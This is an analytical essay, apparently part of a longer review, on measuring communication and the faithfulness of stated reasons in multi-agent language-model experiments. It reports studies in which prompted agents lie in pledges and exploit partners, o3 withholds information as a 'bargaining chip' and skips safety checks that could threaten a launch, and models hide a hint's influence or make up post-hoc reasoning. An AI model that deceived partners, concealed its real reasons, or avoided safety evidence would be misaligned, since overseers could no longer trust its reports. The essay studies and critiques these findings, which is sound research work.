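A message can match what its sender does without affecting anyone else. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes positive signaling, where an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what another agent believes or does.

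Pairs of small neural networks learned by trial and error to play simple games. The payoffs changed at random each round, and the networks could exchange symbols before acting. The symbols came to match the sender's next action. In the smallest games, the networks scored 0.202 on a measure that is 0 when messages carry no information about the sender's action.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the partner saw it. The senders' original messages could no longer influence the partner, but they still scored 0.198. The match arose because each network used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action. When separate networks handled the two tasks, the score fell to 0.028.

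Lowe and colleagues also tested directly whether messages affected the trained networks' choices. They replaced the message a network had received with each of the other possible messages and checked whether its choice changed. The message made almost no difference in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The networks could predict their partner's action about as well from the payoffs alone as with the message.

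Language models produce words and actions with one network, so a match between the two does not show that the words had any effect. To test whether a message influenced an AI agent, researchers can rerun the agent's turn with a different message and compare its choices. Lowe and colleagues warn against blanking the message, because a network may fail when its input looks unusual, even if the missing message contained nothing useful. A plausible message from another episode is a fairer substitute.

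Comparing messages with the listener's actions is a weaker test, and it can fail to detect that the listener is using the messages. Suppose a sender always announces its move truthfully and the listener always makes the best reply. If the payoffs vary so that the best reply to each message is A in half of the games and B in the other half, the listener will choose A and B equally often after each message. Across all the games, the messages will seem to have had no effect, although the listener used every one.

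The trust game provides better evidence of how messages affected A players than of what made B players cooperate. The researchers paired players by shuffled numbers, so a trusting A was no more likely than a suspicious A to receive a promise. Across both versions, 79% of A players trusted B after receiving a promise, compared with 37% of those who didn't receive one. The promise itself, or the friendlier or fuller wording that came with it, must have made A players more willing to trust B.

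Not every A was persuaded, and this affects how to read the failures. The 48 pairs in which B promised ended as follows:

| | $5 version | $7 version |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted, B rolled | 16 | 14 |
| A trusted, B kept the money | 6 | 2 |
| A refused, B had chosen to roll | 2 | 6 |
| A refused, B had chosen to keep the money | 0 | 2 |

In the $5 version, most failures after a promise happened because B broke it. In the $7 version, six of the ten happened because A did not believe a B who was going to keep the promise. A roll paid A $10 on average, compared with a certain $7 for not trusting, so trusting paid more on average if the chance of a roll was above 70%. Since 83% of promisers rolled, A's doubts were usually mistaken, though a cautious player might still prefer the certain $7. These six failures are closer to miscoordination than to conflict, but a coder who knew only that B had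 promised and the deal had failed might well have blamed B.

A listener can also take a message seriously without changing its action. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023) models chat as making a player more confident, but not certain, that its partner will cooperate. Whether the extra confidence changes the player's action depends on the payoffs.

Take Anwar and Georgalos's game, which lasted five rounds on average. Suppose that a player must choose between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects, and that the partner will do one or the other. The player's expected points are:

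| | Partner starts by cooperating | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts by cooperating | 150 | 68 |
| Player always defects | 105 | 85 |

Cooperating gains 45 points with a cooperative partner and loses 17 with an uncooperative one. It is the better choice if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/62, or about 27%. A message that raises a player's estimate of that chance from 20% to 35% should therefore change its choice, but a far more convincing message that raises it from 35% to 90% should not. In Andres's own experiment, people who could chat still cooperated less when being betrayed meant a larger loss. They would have had no reason to consider that loss if the chat had made them certain that their partners would cooperate.

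### How much a message reveals, in bits

Lowe and colleagues' score for signaling is a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For messages *m* and actions *a*, it is

I = sum over all *m* and *a* of p(*m*, *a*) × log₂ [p(*m*, *a*) / (p(*m*) × p(*a*))]

Here p(*m*, *a*) is how often that message and that action occur together. If messages and actions are unrelated, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the messages carry no information about the actions. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

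In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, giving the agents one of three personas. Neutral agents had no special instructions, benevolent agents cared about their opponent's payoff and did not wish to deceive, and deceptive agents were free to mislead if it served them. The researchers measured how much a message revealed about the sender's next action beyond what the players' last moves had already shown. The benevolent agents' messages carried 0.50 bits of this information, the neutral agents' 0.49 and the deceptive agents' 0.02.

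If an agent cooperates in half of its rounds and announces a move each time, its messages carry 0.50 bits when its announcements are right 89% of the time, and 0.02 bits when they are right 58% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. In the actual games, deceptive agents pledged cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and in 75% of those in which they cooperated. A pledge from such an agent therefore favoured defection by a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

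A value near zero doesn't by itself show that an agent lied, although Tirapongprasert and colleagues treat it as a sign of lying. An honest agent that promises to cooperate every round and always does so also scores 0, because its partner had no uncertainty to remove. An agent that always announces the opposite of its move scores as high as one that makes the same moves and always tells the truth, because a partner who noticed the pattern could predict every move. An analyst also needs to know how often the messages were false. By the researchers' count, benevolent agents broke none of their cooperative signals, neutral agents broke 1.1% and deceptive agents broke 84%.

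These messages are unusually good evidence of lying because the program told each agent which action it had already chosen and only then asked for a message, which the opponent read before the next round. An agent that wrote "I'm cooperating" just after choosing to defect was misreporting a choice stated in its prompt, rather than breaking a promise. But the researchers had invited the deceptive agents to mislead, so the 84% doesn't measure how often agents would do so uninvited.

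The experiment also imitated accidents by reversing each chosen action with a probability of 10%. Anyone who saw only the actions that took effect would therefore think that an agent that always meant to cooperate had broken about one pledge in ten. The researchers had a record of the original choices, which most logs of real systems lack.

They sorted the messages with regular expressions (fixed text patterns) and do not report how well the resulting labels agreed with human readers' labels. One agent wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped both sides could cooperate afterwards. A pattern that matches "cooperate" would count this honest warning as a pledge, and then as a lie when the agent defected. Sorting messages into types can only lose information, so the full messages may have revealed more than half a bit.

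In a second game, dishonest messages were still associated with changes in other agents' behavior. Four agents shared an orchard, and each chose in every round whether to harvest apples or clean up pollution, which earned the cleaner nothing but kept the apples growing. In groups of one deceptive agent and three benevolent ones, the deceptive agent earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. In groups with one deceptive agent, the others cleaned more often when messages were allowed, while the deceptive agents pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested.

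The lies may have fooled the others, or the three benevolent agents may have encouraged each other to clean, since opening the channel let them write to one another too. Replacing only the deceptive agent's messages would separate the two explanations. The group's total rose from 10.18 to 11.27, so an analyst who judged cooperation by the total alone would record an improvement and overlook the exploitation.

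### Correcting for coder errors

Labelling errors distort all of these comparisons, especially those involving rare categories. The coder in the kappa example correctly labelled 90% of the conflicts and 90% of the other breakdowns, but still labelled 18% of breakdowns as conflicts when only 10% were.

The total can be corrected if the coder's error rates are known. Sensitivity is the share of true conflicts that the coder labels as conflicts, and specificity is the share of other cases that it labels as something else. The observed share of conflicts is made up of correct labels and false alarms:

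observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. The correction recovers the number of conflicts but can't identify which labels are wrong.

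The correction formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. In that case, the coder uses the label equally often for conflicts and for everything else. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the same coder labelled 5% of another set of breakdowns as conflicts, the corrected share would be about −6%, which would mean the assumed error rates don't fit those cases or the sample is too small.

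Even when the corrected share of conflicts looks sensible, it may be very uncertain. Suppose researchers estimate the 90% specificity from 100 cases known not to be conflicts. The true specificity could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%, which would put the corrected share between 3% and 16%.

Correcting for coding errors can mislead when the coder's error rates differ between groups. For example, two AI models, one polite and one blunt, might each have conflicts in 10% of their breakdowns. If the coder's sensitivity is 90% for both models, but its specificity is 90% for the polite model and 80% for the blunt one, it will label 18% of the polite model's breakdowns as conflicts and 27% of the blunt model's. Correcting both figures with the polite model's error rates gives 10% and 21%, which widens a gap that coding errors created. Researchers therefore need to measure error rates on the same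 kind of cases as their data, and separately for each group they compare.

Coding errors unrelated to the outcome usually make real differences look smaller. Suppose agents broke a promise in 80% of conflicts and 40% of other breakdowns. If half of the cases the coder labels as conflicts are actually something else, the rate among all cases with that label is only 60%. The rate among cases with other labels is still about 40%, so the measured gap is about 20 points instead of 40.

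Anwar and Georgalos checked for such problems by repeating their main analyses on 386 sets of messages that they had also coded by hand. The overall pattern held, but some links weakened. Proposals to cooperate significantly predicted cooperation at the 5% level with the human codes (p = 0.029) but not with the program's (p = 0.092). The share of threats carried out after a defection was 61% by the human codes and 47% by the program's, though each figure is based on about 20 cases.

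Larger tests suggest that such changes are common. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models tested led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and labels from small models for about one in two. Researchers can also reach wrong conclusions deliberately, by trying different models and prompts until they get the result they want.

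One remedy is to have experts label a random sample of the same data. Naoki Egami and colleagues (2023) developed one such method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It keeps the program's label for every case the experts did not check. For each case they did check, it adds to the program's label the difference between the expert's label and the program's, divided by the probability that the case was chosen for checking.

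Suppose the program labels 180 of 1,000 breakdowns as conflicts, and experts check a random 100 of the 1,000. They would typically find about nine false alarms and one missed conflict, a net overcount of eight. Each checked case represents ten breakdowns, so the corrected total is 180 − 80 = 100. Researchers can adjust the labels in the same way for use in a regression. They don't need to assume that the program makes the same errors in every group, because the random sample reflects whatever errors it makes. However, a small group may contain too few checked cases for a precise estimate.

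The method treats the experts' labels as the truth. This is reasonable for promises, since people mostly agree on how to label them. Experts often disagree about what caused a breakdown, so for causes the corrected figure estimates what those particular experts would have decided if they had read every case.

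## When the reasons agents give are not the real ones

Experts who label the cause of a breakdown often rely on the agents' own explanations, which can mislead them. Suppose an agent promises to send a file, doesn't send it, and later writes that it ran out of time. The agent may have decided to keep the file and invented an excuse. It may not know why it failed to send the file, and may have come up with a plausible reason afterwards in good faith. Or it may really have run out of time, but only because it put its own work first, so the reason is true but incomplete.

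An analyst who accepts the explanation would record a competence failure in every case, even if the agent kept the file on purpose. Analysts can sometimes detect a deliberate excuse because the agent told someone else a different story, as Cicero did in its messages to Germany. A reason that the agent made up in good faith or left incomplete is harder to catch, because the agent may give everyone the same account.

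### What people can report about their own choices

The best-known evidence about people comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop, asked 52 people which pair was best, and then asked why. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. People explained their choice by the qualities of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

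If position had made no difference, about 25% of people would have chosen each pair. On these figures, at least 15 of every 40 people who chose the right-hand pair did so because of its position. The other 25 might have chosen it anyway, so the experiment does not show which denials were wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices, and instead infer a reason from general ideas about why people do things. In the main reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that this claim was too broad and almost impossible to disprove, because any correct explanation could be dismissed as a lucky inference. They also pointed out that researchers find the causes by comparing many people, whereas each participant knows only their own case. Smith and Miller accepted that people are sometimes wrong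 about their reasons, but thought researchers should ask when people are right.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts fairly accurately if they speak while doing a task, but less accurately if they have to explain themselves afterwards. By that standard, an agent's answers in an interview after a breakdown are weaker evidence than notes it made while deciding what to do.

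### Does a model's written reasoning reflect what drove its answer?

Many language models write out a "chain of thought" before answering, which researchers call faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether models that switched to the hinted answer acknowledged the hint in their reasoning. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases in their tests and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

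Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the definition of acknowledgment was broader.

How often models appear to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on how acknowledgment is defined. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge 10,276 cases in which a hint appeared to have changed the answer, and it found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of them. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, found one in 82.6%. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases and the second method in 97.3%. A model can easily mention the professor without admitting to relying on the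 opinion. Some unacknowledged switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, because each model answered each version of a question only once and might have changed its answer anyway.

A cruder keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. They may also omit the hint because a final answer leaves out most of the working, so the gap alone doesn't show whether a model intended to mislead or just gave an incomplete explanation. The same problem affected GPT-5.1's scores for how aware models were of their broken promises.

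An agent in a group gets much of its information from files and other agents' messages rather than from a user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues about a person's preferences, such as their politics. All 15 were less likely to record a decision to tailor their answer when the clue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

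Some of the answers may have matched the person's preference by chance, although Gema and colleagues used only cases in which the model took no firm position without the clue. If their result extends to messages between agents, an agent that changes its plan because of a partner's message may often not say so in its reasoning.

Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this on standard test questions, for example when a model argued for the same answer to two questions even though that answer could not be right for both. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study that traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained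 their choice by praising the stockings.

Written reasoning can still be useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. An agent may need to write out a complicated plan to deceive two partners, but it can ignore a request without writing anything down. Its reasoning is therefore probably better evidence of the plan than of why it ignored the request.

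Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. Other models first saw an answer, such as a diagnosis, and predicted the answer to a similar case. They then predicted it again with the help of the first model's explanation. The researchers calculated what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

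share of possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the share of errors corrected is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained real information but left most errors uncorrected. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

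GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations when it had to decide whether a car should drive on into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to drive on and said it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle could not account for both choices, so it was at best incomplete.

### Testing a reason by changing the conditions

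The same method can test any stated reason that leads to a prediction. The researcher changes the condition that supposedly mattered, keeps everything else the same, and runs the model many times, since its answers vary. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to explain a mistake by the model Gemma-3-27B. Asked about a short program that generated random numbers, Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. The program's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had caused most of the errors.

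Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that if replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, that step was irrelevant.

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, used changed conditions to check the reasons that four models gave for a decision. Each model could inspect safety evidence before launching a product, usually at a cost, or launch immediately. An automated coder classed 92–100% of their explanations as weighing expected costs and benefits. Tafveez then edited one factor at a time in selected cases in which a model had skipped the inspection:

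- Removing the cost led the models to inspect in 91–100% of cases, and they nearly always mentioned the change.
- Presenting the evidence as a report they could look for, instead of scattered records, changed 48–80% of decisions, but the models mentioned this in only 20–68% of their explanations.
- Raising the probability of a problem to 70% changed 30% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions, although it mentioned the higher probability at least 92% of the time.

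The second result is evidence that the explanations are incomplete. The third is weaker evidence against their honesty, because a factor can be part of an honest calculation without changing the result. Suppose a model inspects only if the probability of a problem, multiplied by the loss an inspection would avoid, exceeds the inspection's cost of 60. If the loss is 50, the product is 5 at a probability of 10% and 35 at a probability of 70%. The model would skip the inspection in both cases, and each time it could truthfully cite the probability. If changing a condition doesn't change the decision, the condition wasn't decisive in that case, but the model may still have considered it.

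Tafveez also looked for a motive that no model had stated: people sometimes avoid information because it would oblige them to act. When inspection was free and created no duties, o3 always inspected. When finding a problem would oblige o3 to fix it, which might delay or cancel the launch, it inspected only 40% of the time. With the duty but no risk of cancellation, the rate was 86%, so o3 seems to have been avoiding mainly the threat to the launch. The coder never labeled an explanation for skipping "strategic ignorance". However, it had to choose "expected value" whenever an explanation compared costs and benefits, so it could have missed this motive even if o3 had hinted at it.

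Researchers can test explanations for broken promises in the same way. Suppose an agent in a public goods game promises 5, gives 0, and explains that it expected the others to give nothing. The researcher can rerun the decision several times, now showing the agent that the others have already given 5. If it gives 5 in nearly every run, its explanation was probably right. If it still gives 0, it was either unwilling to contribute or unable to work out what to do. With people, the researcher has to compare groups, as Vanberg did by switching partners, because the same person can't make the decision again without remembering the first time.

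Such experiments would be less necessary if agents had special knowledge of their own reasons, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same examples. The results may differ because Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from much larger models, while Karvonen and colleagues' small models only answered yes or no.

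### Ten agents who could share for free

Yadav and colleagues both changed the conditions of a game and examined the reasons agents stated. Ten copies of a model could share information for free, and the system sometimes took over either the requests or the answers. The first three columns of figures show each of the eight models' group output as a percentage of the ceiling set by a simple program. The last column shows the share of the agents' private thoughts that contained words about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting their own needs first.

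| Model | Ordinary game | System makes requests | System answers requests | Thoughts about withholding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 8.1 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
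| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini could do the work but chose not to share. The models did almost perfectly when they only had to ask and submit, but stayed below 20% of the ceiling when the system asked on their behalf. Some of o3's thoughts seem to confirm this. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game required agents to trade.

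To test remedies, the researchers either told the agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished tasks immediately, or paid them $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The instructions raised o3's output by 82.6%, while the payment raised it by 190.7%. We would expect payment to help more if the model understood what to do but lacked a reason to do it.

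### Were the models unwilling to share?

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is much weaker. Its thoughts hardly ever mentioned withholding, even though the runs they came from averaged only 27.2 completed tasks, compared with 102.8 in the ordinary game. It had also answered nearly every request in the ordinary game, so any unwillingness to share would have had to appear mainly when the system took over making requests.

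Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall in that version to agents withholding, delaying or altering information. But the agents also had to submit their own tasks, and two of the three supposedly unwilling models became much worse at this:

| Model | Requests answered, ordinary game (%) | Requests answered, system asks (%) | Ready tasks submitted, ordinary game (%) | Ready tasks submitted, system asks (%) |
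|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.6 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4 | 65.0 | 95.1 | 70.5 |
| o3 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 44.6 | 42.6 |

o3-mini answered 76.5% of requests, down from 94.6%, which could explain some of the drop in performance. If all four pieces for a task have to come from partners who answer independently, the chance of getting them all on the first try falls from 80% (0.946⁴) to 34% (0.765⁴). But unwillingness to share can't explain why o3-mini also left 39% of its ready tasks unsubmitted, which lowered its own revenue and helped nobody. Nor can it explain why GPT-5-mini's groups completed 38.0 tasks instead of 78.7, since GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests than before.

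The volume of messages may have overwhelmed these models. The system repeated its requests every round until the information arrived, so a group that fell behind would receive more and more of them. For o3-mini, messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, and messages per game rose from roughly 450 to 800. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did much better when the system made requests on their behalf, but they answered quickly enough to stop the requests from piling up.

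Even the fall in o3-mini's response rate is uncertain. An appendix on longer and shorter games lists the rate as 70.5% for what appears to be the same ordinary game. If that is the right figure to compare, o3-mini answered a slightly larger share of requests when the system made them.

GPT-5-mini's response to the remedies also doesn't fit simple unwillingness. The explicit instructions raised its output by 99.3%, while the payment raised it by 74.5%. Groups completed 156.8 tasks with the instructions and 137.3 with the payment, and the 95% intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance. A model that understood the task but was unwilling to share should have responded at least as strongly to the payment. Yadav and colleagues attribute the gain from instructions to better competence, although they had classed GPT-5-mini as unwilling. Its response rate rose to about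 60% under both remedies, so the instructions probably also helped in some other way, such as by prompting it to ask for everything it needed.

The evidence against o3 is stronger, but it is also consistent with a misunderstanding of the game. One of o3's thoughts was "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Senders always kept a copy of what they sent. The published instructions told agents to "transfer" information without mentioning this, though an agent could have noticed that the items it had sent were still on its list. If o3 believed it would lose any information it shared, its thoughts about bargaining would reflect that mistake more than a lack of concern for the group.

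Withholding also doesn't explain why o3 submitted fewer than half of its ready tasks in the ordinary game. It submitted all of them when the system answered the requests, so handling other agents' requests may have distracted it from its own work.

The private thoughts have limits as evidence too. Yadav and colleagues classified them with text patterns, which could misread a sentence such as "I won't withhold anything". Such errors probably don't account for the difference between 39.3% for o3 and zero for Gemini-2.5-Pro. A more serious problem is that the example response placed the thoughts after the actions. If the agents followed that order, they wrote down their choices before their thoughts. The researchers acknowledge that the thoughts may justify choices rather than determine them, but still conclude that the failures were deliberate.

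Rivalry may have been part of the motive, since every agent could see a list of the others' revenues. When the researchers hid this list, output rose by 48.8% for GPT-5-mini and 22.1% for o3, but fell by 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. They removed public system messages and the agents' records of their earlier thoughts at the same time, so the gains may not have come from hiding the revenues.

A few changes to the game would help separate these explanations. The researchers could tell agents that they keep a copy of everything they send, and see whether o3 still withholds. They could have the system submit finished tasks, so that the agents' only job is to answer requests. They could also vary the number of automated requests. If o3-mini answered nearly all requests when there were few, but a much smaller share when there were many, overload would be a better explanation than unwillingness.

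### Planting an agent that breaks its word

A different kind of test starts with a known cause and checks whether coders can identify it. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four models play a five-round stag hunt in which each player broadcast one word before acting. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10 points. Otherwise, those who hunted stag earned 0 and those who hunted hare earned 3. In some games, they replaced one model with a fixed program that always broadcast "stag" and hunted hare.

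The other three players hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% in the second, after they had seen the planted agent's choice. In games without a planted agent, the rate fell only from 98% to 91%. A coder who saw only the second round might find that several players had said "stag" but hunted hare. The planted agent had started the breakdown, though, and the others were mostly protecting themselves. Because the researchers know which agent they planted, they can check whether coders blame the right one.

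This planted agent can't be used to check whether coders read motives correctly, because it was a program with no preferences. Its choices did not look greedy either. Hunting hare always earns 3 points, while hunting stag with three willing partners earns 10, so the agent gave up 7 points whenever the others trusted it. A coder who looked for a selfish gain would find none. A language model with secret instructions to pursue another goal would be a better test of motive, because it would have to write its own messages and excuses.

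Researchers also need to plant other kinds of causes, or they will learn only how often coders say "conflict" when conflict is the right answer. In a second set of games, they could give an honest player instructions that swap the meanings of "stag" and "hare". In a third, they could have the system change an honest player's stag to hare, imitating a technical fault. In all three sets, some players would announce stag and appear to hunt hare.

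Suppose coders choose "conflict" in 18 of 20 games with a deceiver and in 6 of 20 with a technical fault. The label then has a likelihood ratio of 3 (90% / 30%) for deception over a fault. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Even coders who identified the deceiver in all 20 games might have a true success rate as low as 83%.

Coders also need difficult cases. An agent that says "stag" and hunts hare five times in a row is easy to spot. El Mir and colleagues also tried an agent that always said "stag" but hunted hare only half the time. The others' cooperation fell more gradually, from 97% in the first round to 48% in the last. This agent resembles a partner who often makes mistakes, so a coder would have to see much more of its behaviour before calling it a deceiver.

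The study also includes breakdowns without a planted agent. All four players hunted stag in 5% of rounds when they knew they could see only their neighbours' messages, but in every round when the researchers hid the same messages without telling them. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the players in the first version worried about what the hidden players might do. But they had also asked those players to consider whether it was "safe to cooperate", and had removed any mention of the number of players from the other version, so the exact trigger is unclear. Coders can still use these games to see what a breakdown looks like when everyone would have done best by cooperating and nobody has arranged a betrayal.

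A planted agent may not be the only cause of a breakdown. In one set of groups, GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round in 8 of 13 games, before anyone had betrayed it, so those groups would have failed in that round even without the planted agent. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the others had all said "stag" but that their different use of capital letters might signal uncertainty. The researchers could test whether the capital letters decided its choice by putting every message in lower case and running the decision again. If GPT-4o still hunted hare, they were not the decisive reason.

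Success with planted causes may not carry over to natural ones, as with the planted errors that Xu and Gao studied. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading a model's internal activity, all of which had helped auditors find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. None of the tools improved predictions of what would change behaviours that had arisen naturally. The trained-in behaviours had often left obvious signs, such as a secret word that appeared in the model's internal activity but nowhere in the prompt. Planted causes are therefore better for ruling out a bad coding method than for proving a good one. If coders can't recognise an agent that the researchers programmed to deceive, their judgments about real breakdowns deserve little trust, but coders who pass the test may have learned to recognise only planted deceivers.
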